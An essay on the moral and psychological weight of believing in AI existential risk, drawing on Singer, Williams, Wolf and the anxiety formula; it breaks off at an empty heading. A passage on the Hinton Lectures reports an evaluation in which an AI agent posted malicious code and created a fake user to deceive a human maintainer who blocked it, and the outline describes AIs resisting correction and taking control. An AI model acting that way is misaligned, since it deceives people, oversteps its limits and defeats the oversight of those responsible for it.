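# The emotional burden of taking AI existential risk seriously

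## What the risk argument says and why it lands on the listener

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Researchers and philosophers have argued for more than two decades about how large the risk is. Some people who hear their argument come away believing that they ought to care more than they do, change their work, or stop making ordinary plans. That belief and the dread that often accompanies it are the emotional burden of taking the risk seriously.

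In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, finished a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in human history, mainly because AI might transform the world within it. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. A series like that normally ends with a call to action, but in *Call to Vigilance* Karnofsky reported "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance". Someone who hears that a company might be worth a billion dollars wants to get going, he wrote, whereas the fitting response to his own thesis was to sit down, think, and "somewhat want to vomit". He did not know which actions would help and which would do harm, so he asked readers to be vigilant: to take the few steps that look good on almost any assumptions,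 learn about AI, move towards a relevant career if the chance comes, meet other interested people, and be ready.

That essay contains both a claim about the world and a demand on a person. The claim, "The odds of transformative AI by 2060 are about even," is true or false whoever reads it, and it doesn't tell anyone what to do. The demand is "Put yourself in a position to act." To get from the claim to the demand, a reader needs further premises about what one person can change and what one person owes to everybody else. Many readers supply those premises without noticing. The result is a felt demand, which means that they experience the risk argument as a demand on their own time, money, attention or character. This can happen even when the speaker has demanded nothing.

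Vigilance looks gentler than a call to action because it doesn't require anyone to quit their job right away. But it is heavier in one respect, because a person can finish signing a petition but never reaches a point of having been vigilant enough. Karnofsky specifically warned readers against doing something and then moving on, though he did offer them a form to fill in, which he conceded might be less satisfying than a donation.

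### The argument in outline

The case for worry starts with companies training AI systems that may soon outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Developers reward outputs that score well with human or automated graders rather than writing a system's goals line by line, and a system can learn to score well without adopting its developers' goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, so a capable system with goals of its own would have reason to gather resources and avoid correction. If AI systems also take over AI research, their abilities could grow faster than people can check them. At some point nobody would be able to stop them, and humanity's future would depend on goals that nobody chose. People who find this argument persuasive think the steps are likely enough, and the end state permanent enough, to deserve great effort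 now, even though they do not consider every step certain.

Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano both made this case at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Hinton won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, and Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Hinton's short version was that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano gave the example of an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude, which posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub in pursuit of its assigned task during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. The episode is good evidence that a present-day system will deceive people to finish a job.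 The much larger claim that such a system could prevail against people determined to switch it off needs other evidence.

Sceptics question the argument's assumptions about an AI's goals. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker's questions about the argument, including whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power and where the precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. Hinton and Pinker agree that intelligence and motives are separate. Hinton infers that a clever system may well want something bad for us, while Pinker has long replied that it need not want to dominate anyone. They disagree about which motives training will produce in practice.

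### How far informed people disagree

Christiano is near the alarmed end of the range. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in control, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. Days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The figures are compatible because they cover different periods and rest on different conditions, but a listener who hears only the coin flip will come away with a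 different belief from one who hears only the 10%.

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on 27 November, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance that within three years AI would speed up AI research so much that progress became self-reinforcing. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 forecast "AI 2027", put the chance of that feedback loop above one half. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control unless the companies slow down substantially, but he did not accept Patel's summary of his view, that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Patel came away thinking that both men believed civilisation needs a plan even at Erdil's odds. A listener who hopes the lower estimate will ease the demand they feel may therefore find that it only postpones it.

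Others reject the extinction claim more or less outright. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", including one in which a machine turns human bodies into raw material for paperclips. Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast "AI 2027". Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He cited the forecast's darker ending, in which an AI kills almost everybody with biological weapons in mid-2030, and Alexander's estimate that the chance of extinction by AI is between one in five and one in three. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI is already doing harm. But Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, assured his readers and the CNN presenter that they need not worry about extinction by 2030. In the Knight First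 Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for thinking of AI like electricity or the internet, as a technology that may transform a great deal without becoming anything like a separate species.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the alarm is not confined to people with something to sell. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is a reasonable answer to the charge of bad faith. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball makes a different objection. He says that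 the industry has set the terms of the debate for years, and that journalists assume the people who build a technology must know best what it will do. The survey is a weaker answer to Ball, because researchers across a whole field can share the same way of framing a question.

Anyone who wants to know how frightened to be will therefore get answers ranging from "don't" to "a coin flip", all from people who have thought about it for years. These people seldom stop at an estimate. Marcus gives the odds and then tells his readers what they should feel. Christiano told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of the people in the room, and that takeover was something "we should be working incredibly hard to avoid". He was speaking from a stage, so "we" included many people who don't work in a laboratory or a ministry, and the sentence doesn't specify what they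 should be working on.

### The communities that met the feeling first

Two overlapping movements took the argument seriously long before the general public did. Effective altruism, which took shape around 2010, asks how people can do the most good with their money or working time, and encourages its members to choose charities and careers on that basis. The rationalist community, which is devoted to reasoning well even when the conclusions are strange, grew up around LessWrong, a website founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had already been writing about the dangers of AI for years. Someone with both sets of habits already accepted that large stakes should guide how they live and that they should believe an odd conclusion if the steps hold, so they already held most of the risk argument's missing premises. Karnofsky told readers that effective altruism was the best place to find others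 who shared the concern.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) opened in Berkeley in 2012 and taught reasoning and decision-making at workshops lasting several days. In late 2016 it announced that it would focus on AI risk. Its staff saw firsthand how the argument affected people who began to believe it, and people in these circles were the first to discuss the emotional effects at length. Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, wrote in January 2020 about the disorientation she had seen. Karnofsky's essay followed in 2021, and in April 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", a post about how to work on the problem while expecting to fail.

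The subject stayed mostly inside those circles until autumn 2026. Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, as *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reported on 9 September, and television presenters began asking guests whether humanity would survive the decade. By October the subject was coming up in therapy. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) relays a Silicon Valley therapist's comment to the *New York Times* about never having seen "an existential threat like this". That same month several hundred researchers, executives, activists and politicians met in Berkeley for a conference called The Curve. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) gives a personal impression of a warm and chatty gathering with "fear and dread bordering on panic" just underneath. Steve Newman, whose institute runs the event, had a different impression,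 though both may be right. He came away sobered by the amount of work ahead and heartened by how ready people seemed to do it.

### Three things that "AI anxiety" runs together

The press has settled on the term "AI anxiety", which is too broad. The therapy provider Thriveworks found that one in four Americans feels anxious about AI, according to KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026). A single percentage like this doesn't distinguish a translator who is losing clients from a student who lies awake over extinction. Therapists' terms can be too broad as well. Coleman quotes Mark Wilkes, who describes "techistential dread" as the vertigo of wondering whether a new advance will "increase opportunities or threaten human thriving", which combines worries about livelihood and survival.

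People who fear for their jobs fear losing income, status, or a skill that took years to learn. Savings or a secure job would ease that fear, and people can feel it strongly even if they think talk of extinction is nonsense. The fear of dying, or of one's children dying, depends on how likely and how soon a person thinks catastrophe is. Someone who finds Erdil's estimate of 2040 more convincing than Christiano's estimate of three years has reason to be less afraid.

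The sense of owing a response differs from either. Suppose a nurse comes to believe that the risk is one in ten, and also learns for certain that nothing she does could change it. Her fear of dying stays the same or gets worse. She no longer has a reason to think she owes something, though she may go on feeling guilty for a while. A man of ninety who expects to die before any of it happens may fear nothing for himself and still feel that he ought to be spending his savings on the problem. The feelings can also occur together. A programmer at an AI company might fear that the product will take her job, that it will kill her, and that she will have helped to build it. The sense of owing, more than the other two, makes belief in the risk a distinctive burden.

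Older fears of extinction seem to have made people feel less responsible for helping to prevent it. For nearly all of Western history, the philosopher Émile Torres argues, people assumed that humanity was indestructible. That changed in the nineteenth century, above all after the 1850s, when physicists saw that the second law of thermodynamics would one day leave the Earth uninhabitable. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, calls what followed an "existential mood", a shared feeling that rests on assumed answers to questions such as how probable extinction is and how soon it might come. Bertrand Russell expressed that mood in 1903, when he mourned that every human achievement would be buried under the ruins of the universe. The belief was bleak, but it gave people nothing to do, because nobody could prevent that kind of extinction. AI existential risk comes from machines that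 identifiable people are building this year and could build more slowly, or differently, or not at all, so a listener can ask, "why am I not helping?"

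## How a claim about extinction becomes a personal duty

Someone who asks that question usually already accepts the premises of an answer: an enormous harm may be coming, few people are working to prevent it, they might be able to help, and anyone who can prevent a great harm with a much smaller sacrifice ought to do so. It follows that they ought to help. The first three premises are factual claims, which can be mistaken. The fourth is a moral principle that philosophers were arguing about long before many people worried about AI.

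### The rescue principle

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote the best-known defence of that principle in November 1971, while millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people ought to stop something bad from happening if they can do so without giving up anything of similar moral weight. His example is an adult who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. Wading in will muddy the adult's clothes, but hardly anyone thinks that is a good enough reason to walk on.

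Singer argued that the principle most people accept in the case of a child drowning in a pond also applies where they don't expect it to. On his view, a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim as a neighbour's child, provided that help can reach both. The duty to save the drowning child is also no weaker if six other adults are standing around doing nothing, since the child's need is just as great. Singer considered someone who gives only £5 because £5 from everybody would be enough. That reasoning would work if everybody else gave £5, but they don't, so a larger gift still prevents suffering that a smaller one would not. By the same logic, people who learn that others have already given enough owe less. If Singer is right, each person who doesn't work on AI risk leaves more for the rest to do, which explains why hearing that hardly anyone is working on it can feel like pressure.

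The principle turns what most people call charity into duty. Under this principle, someone who buys clothes to look well dressed, when the money could have fed a refugee, has done something wrong. Singer accepted that, with so much preventable suffering in the world, people ought to be "working full time" to relieve it and should give until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped others. A weaker version of the principle lets people stop once they would have to sacrifice anything morally significant. Singer thought even this version would shrink or end the consumer society.

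Singer chose famine partly because it was clear that people were starving and that donors could feed them. With AI risk, informed people disagree about whether the danger is real, and Karnofsky asked for vigilance largely because he could not tell which actions would help. Singer's principle concerns what people can prevent, so it is easier to apply to a child drowning in a pond than to an uncertain risk. To apply it to extinction, a listener has to replace "I can save this child" with "I might slightly lower the chance that everyone dies", and then decide how much that small reduction is worth.

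### How much is at stake depends on who counts

The usual tool for that decision is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a tiny chance of preventing a vast loss can outweigh a certainty of preventing a small one.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this reasoning its most extreme numbers. He calculated that humanity could support so many people by spreading through the local supercluster of galaxies that each second of delay forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay loses little compared with never getting there. By his estimate, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He argued that utilitarians, who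 judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, should therefore make reducing existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four".

Those numbers depend on counting it as a loss when people who could have existed never do. Bostrom also considered the view that the only people who matter are those who are alive or will live in any case. If none of them can expect to live long enough to benefit from settling space, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That is a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease, and Bostrom concluded that preventing it would be "very important but not completely dominating". Where a person should put their effort would then depend on what they are good at.

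Bostrom then added that some people now alive might survive to enjoy enormously long and rich lives if the technology arrives in time. Anyone who cares mainly about people alive today therefore has a reason to want speed as well as safety. So two people can agree that the stakes are huge, yet one can feel a duty to slow AI down and the other a duty to speed it up.

### One invented career

A hypothetical example shows how this reasoning applies to one person's working hours. All its numbers are invented except the world's population. Suppose that 10,000 people spend their careers on AI risk and together cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With 8.2 billion people alive, that reduction is worth 82 million expected lives, or 8,200 for each worker. A career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years lasts 80,000 hours, so each worker saves about one expected life for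 every ten hours of work.

Suppose one of them takes a four-hour evening off. By this arithmetic, working those hours would have saved four tenths of a life in expectation. She has harmed nobody, and no particular person will die because she watched a film, but she begins to feel that she owed those hours to her work.

If she suspects that the figures are too generous and cuts the effect tenfold, she still saves 820 lives over her career, or one for every 98 hours of work. An evening off now means forgoing about one twenty-fifth of a life. That is less alarming, but the comparison with the pond still applies, because most people would give up an evening for one chance in 25 of saving a drowning child. They would probably do it again the following night, and the calculation sets no point at which she can stop.

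The example counts only people alive today. Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future* starts from a cautious estimate that humanity has a billion more years, with at least a billion people alive at any time, which allows for at least 10 million billion lives. With that figure, each worker in the invented career would save 125,000 expected lives an hour, which would outweigh any ordinary reason for going home.

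### Where the arithmetic is weak

Dividing 82 million by 10,000 gives the average per worker, but someone deciding whether to join needs to know what one more person would add. That may be less than the average if the best people and the most promising projects are already in place. If every doubling of the workforce cut the risk by the same amount, the ten-thousandth worker would add about a ninth of the average, or roughly 890 lives. But if the field lacks a crucial skill, the next person who has it may add far more than the average.

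If a person turns down a job, someone else may take it. If the replacement would do nine tenths as much good, she would add only the remaining tenth by taking the job herself. This reasoning weakens the duty to take a job that plenty of good candidates want, but it can also push people towards work they hate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) describes a case invented by the English philosopher, in which George can take a job making weapons of mass destruction. If he refuses, his family will be poor and the job will go to someone who will do more harm in it, so on a utilitarian calculation he should accept. By the same reasoning, a person who fears what an AI company is building may conclude that she has to work there.

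The effort could also make matters worse. If a project has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit is a tenth of what its supporters hope for. At even odds it is zero. This concern applies to AI. A footnote in Mogensen's paper includes suggestions from others on where to donate to reduce particular dangers, and one of the two organisations it lists for AI is OpenAI, which has since become one of the companies competing to build the most powerful systems. A donor who followed the suggestion may have reduced the risk or added to it, and people who have thought hard about the matter disagree about which.

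Applying all three corrections to the invented career reduces the estimate from 8,200 lives saved to about nine, or one for every four and a half years of full-time work. That is probably too low, because the corrections for marginal effect and for how easily she could be replaced partly overlap. Almost nothing else she could do would be as good as saving 8,200 lives. Nine is still a great deal for one person, but a career in public health, or regular donations to it, might do better. Her duty may then be to work on something other than AI.

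Fatigue is the only correction to the example that produces a stopping point. The example treats the seventieth hour of work in a week as equal to the tenth. Singer conceded that people who wear themselves out become less effective, though he gave no figures. If an extra hour tonight adds half an hour's worth of good work and spoils an hour tomorrow, a person does more good by going to bed. But by the same calculation, she should stop only when another hour of work would do no good, or when she could do more good by using the hour differently. For a healthy person, that point may come long after she wants to stop.

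### Heroic responsibility

In the invented example, each worker answers for a share of the result. People who grew up with the rationalist community's fiction may hold themselves to a stricter standard, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named "heroic responsibility" in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction. LessWrong's short reference entry *Heroic responsibility* defines it as a duty to see a job finished whatever it takes, without leaving any of that duty to anyone else. In chapter 75, Harry tells Hermione that she can't consider her job done once she has told a teacher that other girls are being bullied. He puts the idea more harshly than the entry does, saying that whatever happens is "always your fault" and that "even trying your best isn't an excuse".

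Harry's standard is more demanding than Singer's principle, which requires people to do what they can. If refugees die despite a donor's best efforts, the donor has done nothing wrong under Singer's principle but has failed by Harry's standard. Someone could work on AI risk as hard as they can for a whole career and still fail by that standard because of other people's decisions.

A later LessWrong post with the same title, *Heroic responsibility*, explains the idea to newcomers with a much more ordinary example. The owner of a car dealership finds that a customer's complaint keeps being passed between the sales, legal, finance and repair departments. Nobody in particular has to deal with it, so the owner must. A commenter offers the grander example of E. D. Morel, who worked for a shipping company in 1891. Morel noticed that its ships carried guns and manacles to the Congo and rubber back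 to Britain, worked out what that meant, and began exposing it, although this wasn't his job.

Another commenter contrasts heroic responsibility with Shapley values, a mathematical way of dividing credit for a joint result. A person's Shapley value is the average amount by which the result improves when they join the group, taken over every order in which the members could have joined. The shares always add up to the whole, so each of the 10,000 identical workers has a share of 8,200 lives. If they all take heroic responsibility, each answers for the full 82 million, and their combined responsibility is 10,000 times the actual loss. The commenter therefore thinks heroic responsibility is mistaken as a belief about blame. It can still be useful as a way of acting when a problem goes unsolved because everyone is waiting for someone else.

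One reader pointed out that countless problems will go unsolved and asked whether one person is responsible for all of them. Others replied that nobody has to take on every problem and that heroic responsibility is a choice. That answer works for a problem at a car dealership, but it may be less helpful to someone who believes that everyone she loves could die, because she is unlikely to feel that she chose the problem.

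### Replies that try to limit the duty

Many philosophers think a moral principle must be wrong if following it would take over a person's whole life. This is called the demandingness objection. They accept that morality can require sacrifices but think there is a limit, and several have tried to explain where it comes from.

Williams thought the problem was more basic than the size of the sacrifice. Utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which is known as negative responsibility. It asks each person to count their own deepest commitments as just one part of the total good, and to drop them whenever that would increase the total. Williams called this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity", where integrity means being whole, with projects of one's own. He objected to treating a person as only a channel through which good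 outcomes flow, because nobody can live that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that he was doing more than offering George as a counterexample.

Williams's argument offers a real answer to a listener oppressed by the arithmetic, because it denies that she has to justify how she spends her evenings from the standpoint of the universe. But he does not say how much she should do, and he thought that utilitarianism sometimes reaches the right verdict. His argument also protects whatever commitments a person already has, so it does not relieve someone whose central project is preventing extinction, because the demand comes from her own project.

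In *Moral Saints* (1982), the American philosopher Susan Wolf imagines a person who meets the demand in full, so that his every action is as morally good as possible. If he is always feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam, he isn't reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving his backhand. A swimmer who gives up other pleasures for the Olympics has one desire that is stronger than the rest. Wolf argues that the wish to be as good as possible also ranks above other desires, so giving them up feels like obeying an order. A utilitarian can allow himself some hobbies if they make him more useful, but he must be ready to abandon them as soon as they don't. Wolf thinks that nobody can love music or roses properly under that condition.

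Wolf concludes that moral ideals need not be the best personal ideals, and that people have sound and not especially selfish reasons to refuse sainthood. In *Saints*, Robert Adams (1984) replied that real saints have joys that nobody else knows and have been controversial more often than dull. That is a fair correction to Wolf's portrait, but it offers little to people who find the demand a misery. Wolf's argument has a larger limitation here. She grants that the happiness gained from a rounded life is "pathetically small" next to the good that a devoted life could do, so anyone who believes that moral reasons always outrank other reasons will take her conclusion as an excuse.

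Samuel Scheffler's proposal keeps the arithmetic and changes the weights. People may count their own welfare for more than a stranger's, up to some limit. Mogensen writes the simplest version as a formula, in which an action is a duty only if it gives the highest total for

*my welfare + (1/k) × everyone else's welfare*

where *k* is a number greater than 1. If *k* is 100, I may refuse to give my life to save 50 strangers but not to save 200.

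How well this works again depends on which people are counted. If the invented career would be as bad for the worker as dying, then on the figure of 8,200 lives she may decline it only if her *k* is above 8,200. Someone with a *k* of 10,000 need not accept more than one chance in 10,000 of drowning to pull the child out of the pond. That morality is timid, but people could still recognise it as a morality. The weights become grotesque when future generations are included. Mogensen calculates that a person could refuse to die for a cut in extinction risk of just over a millionth of a percentage point only if she valued her own life above those of a hundred million strangers. If humanity might spread to the stars and run minds on computers, *k* has to exceed 1 followed by 20 zeros. She would then have no duty to take a risk far smaller than that of driving to the supermarket, even if taking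 it were certain to save billions of people.

Shelly Kagan raised another problem for Scheffler's weights. If my interests count for more when I fail to help people, they seem to count for more when I harm people too. A *k* of 10,000 would let me kill for a sufficiently large gain, and nobody who makes the demandingness objection wants that. The permission needs a separate rule against doing harm, which can't be derived from the size of the sacrifice.

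Liam Murphy argued from fairness that a person has to do no more than she would have to do if everyone did their part, so she need not make up for those who don't. On this view, the duty in the invented example is small. Ten thousand careers come to 800 million hours, or about six minutes for each person alive. Most people could not do the work themselves and would have to pay someone else to do it, but each person's share of the bill would also be modest. Singer would reply, as he did about the £5, that six minutes each is enough only if everyone else contributes too.

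Mogensen has a different doubt: six minutes is the fair share of a fixed task, but reducing the risk to the whole future is open-ended. If everyone complied, they would go on to the next percentage point, and then the one after. Compliance by later generations increases the demand further. A long future is more likely if our descendants are careful than if they are reckless, so their compliance gives us far more to protect now, and each of us has to do more. Murphy's principle also doesn't excuse a person from making up for earlier generations that failed in their duty by pushing ahead with dangerous technologies, because it covers only what people could still do from now on.

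Some defenders of utilitarianism take a more hopeful line. Elizabeth Ashford, whose argument Mogensen also examines, blames the harshness of the duty on the state of the world. Morality asks so much because extreme poverty is a constant emergency, and in better times it would ask for less. Many people who fear AI could say something similar and plan to live normally once the danger has passed. Mogensen tests the idea on an economic model with no emergency in it. Everybody in a generation is equally well off, and the only question is how much they should save for those who come later. The best rate of saving is approximately

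*(r − δ) / ηr*

where *r* is the return on savings, *δ* is the chance of extinction in each period, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a return of 4%, an extinction risk of 0.1% and *η* set at 1, people should save about 97.5% of everything they produce. More realistic models give lower figures, and one that Mogensen cites still comes out at up to 50%. The model isn't about AI, but it does damage the hope that a principle this strict would relent once the crisis was over.

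### Whether asking too much is a fault

All these replies assume that a moral principle can be wrong because it demands too much. David Sobel denies this in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*. He imagines Joe, who has two healthy kidneys, and Sally, who will die without one of them. A principle that requires Joe to give up a kidney seems to demand too much of him. But a principle that lets Joe keep both leaves Sally to die, and her loss is greater than his. People who call only the first principle demanding have already decided that the sacrifices morality requires of a helper matter more than the losses it allows someone in need to suffer. They may be right, but then that decision limits the duty, and the objection that the principle demands too much adds nothing.

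Kagan made a related point with cases of heavy sacrifice that everybody accepts. Morality forbids a man to murder a rich uncle he dislikes, even though obeying may cost him a fortune, and decent people don't complain that the rule is too demanding. Sobel, who stood by his argument in a later article, *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, concludes that people should reject utilitarianism only for some reason independent of its demands. Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the demandingness objection*, argues instead that our sense that a principle is too demanding comes from unreliable sources, so it is poor evidence that the principle is false.

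Sobel's challenge is strong when the people at risk are alive. Everyone now living is in Sally's position, including the worker's own children, and they could all complain about a morality that lets capable people stay at home. The challenge is much weaker for people in the distant future. Mogensen points out that any action with large long-run effects also changes who will be born. If we neglect the future, most of the people who live in it will be no worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed, and those who are never born can't complain. A duty to serve the far future also takes help away from people who are desperately poor today. Mogensen had found Sobel's kind of argument one of the best defences of utilitarianism, and its failure here inclined him to think the theory less plausible.

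The astronomical version of the duty, in which every hour is worth thousands of lives, rests on a disputed view about people who may never exist, and a person can reject that view without being callous to anyone. The version based on people now alive is much smaller but harder to dismiss. To limit it, she needs a reason like the one Williams offered, about whose life it is, and not only the objection that the duty is too demanding.

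Singer distinguishes between what we should require of others and what we ought to do ourselves. Some have long argued that a moral code should stay within ordinary people's reach, since otherwise they may give up on it altogether. Singer replied that this bears only on what we should require of others. A campaigner who accepts this distinction can ask the public for one phone call and privately believe that she owes everything.

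### Why a good reply may not lift the demand

Someone can decide that Williams or Scheffler is right and feel just as burdened as before, partly because most of the replies show, at best, that it isn't wrong for her to stay at home. She can still think it would be better to go, and if she believes the arithmetic, she knows how much better. She may have hoped to hear that she had nothing to feel bad about, but these replies only allow her to be less good. Wolf, after defending the choice of Jane Austen over Mother Teresa as a role model, acknowledges that it would be absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was the morally better person.

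Doubt about whether she is allowed to rest can also revive her sense of obligation. Suppose she thinks it 80% likely that Scheffler's permission covers her and 20% likely that Singer's strict principle is true. If she is used to multiplying stakes by probabilities, she can do the same with moral theories. A fifth of 8,200 lives is 1,640, so the evening off again seems hard to justify. Philosophers dispute whether it makes sense to average over moral theories in this way, but even without a defensible method, she may worry that she has talked herself into the comfortable answer.

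How strongly people feel a duty also depends on what others around them do. Singer observed that people feel less guilty about doing nothing when they can point to others who are doing nothing, though he insisted that this doesn't change what they owe. If he is right about the feeling, people should also feel guiltier when those around them are acting. A programmer whose friends have all left their jobs to work on AI safety may feel guilty about staying in hers, even if she has excellent reasons, while a cousin who accepts the same estimate of the risk but has no such friends may feel little guilt.

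Williams thought it a mistake to expect people to feel responsible only for what is their fault. He described a driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Telling the driver that he isn't to blame and so shouldn't feel bad would be true but obtuse, because what people have done becomes part of the story of their lives, whether or not they meant to do it. Someone who decides against a career in AI safety has done nothing comparable, but she can imagine looking back after a catastrophe, when her choice would be part of her story too, and she may feel some of that regret in advance. An argument that she isn't at fault doesn't remove the regret, and she isn't confused to keep feeling it. How strongly she feels it will depend partly on how prone she is to guilt.

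## Why the dread does not switch off

Most anxious people get some relief when the exam ends, the biopsy result arrives or the plane lands. People who fear AI can go for years without such a moment, and a year in which nothing terrible happened may leave them no calmer. They feel dread, a lasting fear of a future harm that seems severe and outside their control. Psychologists have several explanations for why fears persist, but they developed them for fears other than AI, and some fit AI better than others.

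### The anxiety formula

Cognitive therapists treat anxiety partly by examining the beliefs that sustain it. The British psychologist Paul Salkovskis condensed those beliefs into a formula, which Freeston, Tiplady and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a model of uncertainty distress in the context of Coronavirus (COVID-19)*, give in words. Written out, it is

*anxiety = (perceived likelihood × perceived awfulness) / (perceived ability to cope + perceived hope of rescue)*

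Suppose a man finds a lump in his neck. He will be more anxious if he thinks it is probably cancer or if he watched a parent die of it, and less anxious if he has got through a serious illness before or if he trusts his hospital. All four factors reflect what he believes, so his anxiety can rise or fall while the lump stays the same.

The formula is a clinical heuristic that helps therapist and patient work out what makes a fear strong. It isn't a measurement, because awfulness and hope have no units. Researchers have rarely tested the whole formula. Freeston and colleagues report good evidence that likelihood and awfulness each matter, but only limited evidence that multiplying them predicts anxiety better than adding them. Milne, Lomax and Freeston (2019) were just as cautious in an earlier survey of the research, *A review of the relationship between intolerance of uncertainty and threat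 appraisal*.

The lower line has mixed support. In *The relationship between risk perception, anxiety and paranoia*, 455 people rated possible events. Those who thought bad events more likely and more harmful tended to be more anxious, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.30, but how controllable they thought the events were had almost no relation to their anxiety. *Response Efficacy and Self-Efficacy*, a study of college students early in the COVID-19 pandemic, suggests otherwise. Students who felt more threatened had less confidence in the protective measures and in their own ability to carry them out, and the researchers concluded that this lower confidence linked threat to anxiety. But the students' existing anxiety may have lowered their confidence.

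### The four terms applied to AI

Informed people disagree most about how likely catastrophe is, and a frightened person is badly placed to judge between them. The charity Anxiety UK gives the example of someone who worries about embarrassing themselves at a work event. As the event approaches and their anxiety grows, embarrassment seems more probable, which makes them more anxious, although the real odds haven't changed. Someone who starts by putting the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% could drift towards 30% in the same way, without hearing a new argument.

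Freeston and colleagues describe how anxiety about a distant threat turns into fear as the threat comes close. They also discuss looming cognitive style, the habit of picturing future threats as growing and speeding closer. In 25 sets of results covering 4,528 people, those with more of this habit tended to worry more. But a person can picture AI this way without the habit, because many forecasters describe an accelerating threat.

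Awfulness is close to its maximum. The formula's numerator has the same form as an expected value, so someone who already multiplies stakes by probabilities may find that the feeling and the calculation reinforce each other. But at the extremes, fear stops growing in proportion to the stakes. Nobody becomes a billion times more frightened on learning that a billion more people could die, and a parent who pictures the death of one child may already be about as frightened as a person can be. This may be why lowering the odds brings so little comfort. If fear were proportional to probability, moving from one in three to one in ten would cut it by more than two thirds, but a one in ten chance of losing one's children is still unbearable to many people.

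Most people who hear about AI risk have little ability to cope with it. A man with cancer can take his medicine and learn to live with the side effects, but nobody can practise living through extinction. People can still cope with the prospect, or with the parts of their lives that feel equally uncertain. In a comment on Anna Salamon's *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), Ben Pace, who later helped run LessWrong, wrote that he had lived in "perpetual fear" at university because he was a poor student and believed that his career depended on his grades. When he realised that he could find work through people who trusted him, he felt more in control of his future and could relax, even though he hadn't changed his mind about the danger from AI.

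Hope of rescue may change most when someone accepts the argument. Most people assume that scientists, officials or somebody else competent would be dealing with any serious danger. Pace compared losing that assumption to losing a religion: "The power that 'made things okay' is gone from the world." It is particularly hard to hope for rescue by experts when some of the best-known experts are sounding the alarm. Trust in some groups may also protect people more than trust in others. Freeston and colleagues cite research on South Korean students during the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease. Students who trusted doctors and the central government saw less risk, but those who trusted the media and local government saw more.

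Because coping and rescue are in the denominator, a small loss of hope should hurt people most when they have little left. If the denominator falls from ten to nine, the result rises by about a tenth, but if it falls from two to one, the result doubles. These numbers are only illustrative, but they fit a familiar pattern in which a resignation or failed bill devastates one person and barely troubles another with the same estimate of the risk.

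In a clinic, the formula is useful mainly because the patient has usually misjudged one of its terms. A patient who is terrified of fainting in shops can learn that she has never fainted in one. A therapist can't correct a fear of AI catastrophe this way, because nobody knows the true likelihood. Telling a patient that 10% is an overestimate means taking sides in a scientific dispute. Freeston and colleagues met a similar difficulty with COVID-19, which was plainly a real threat. They concluded that some distress is to be expected in such a situation and does not necessarily indicate a disorder.

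### Which risks people dread

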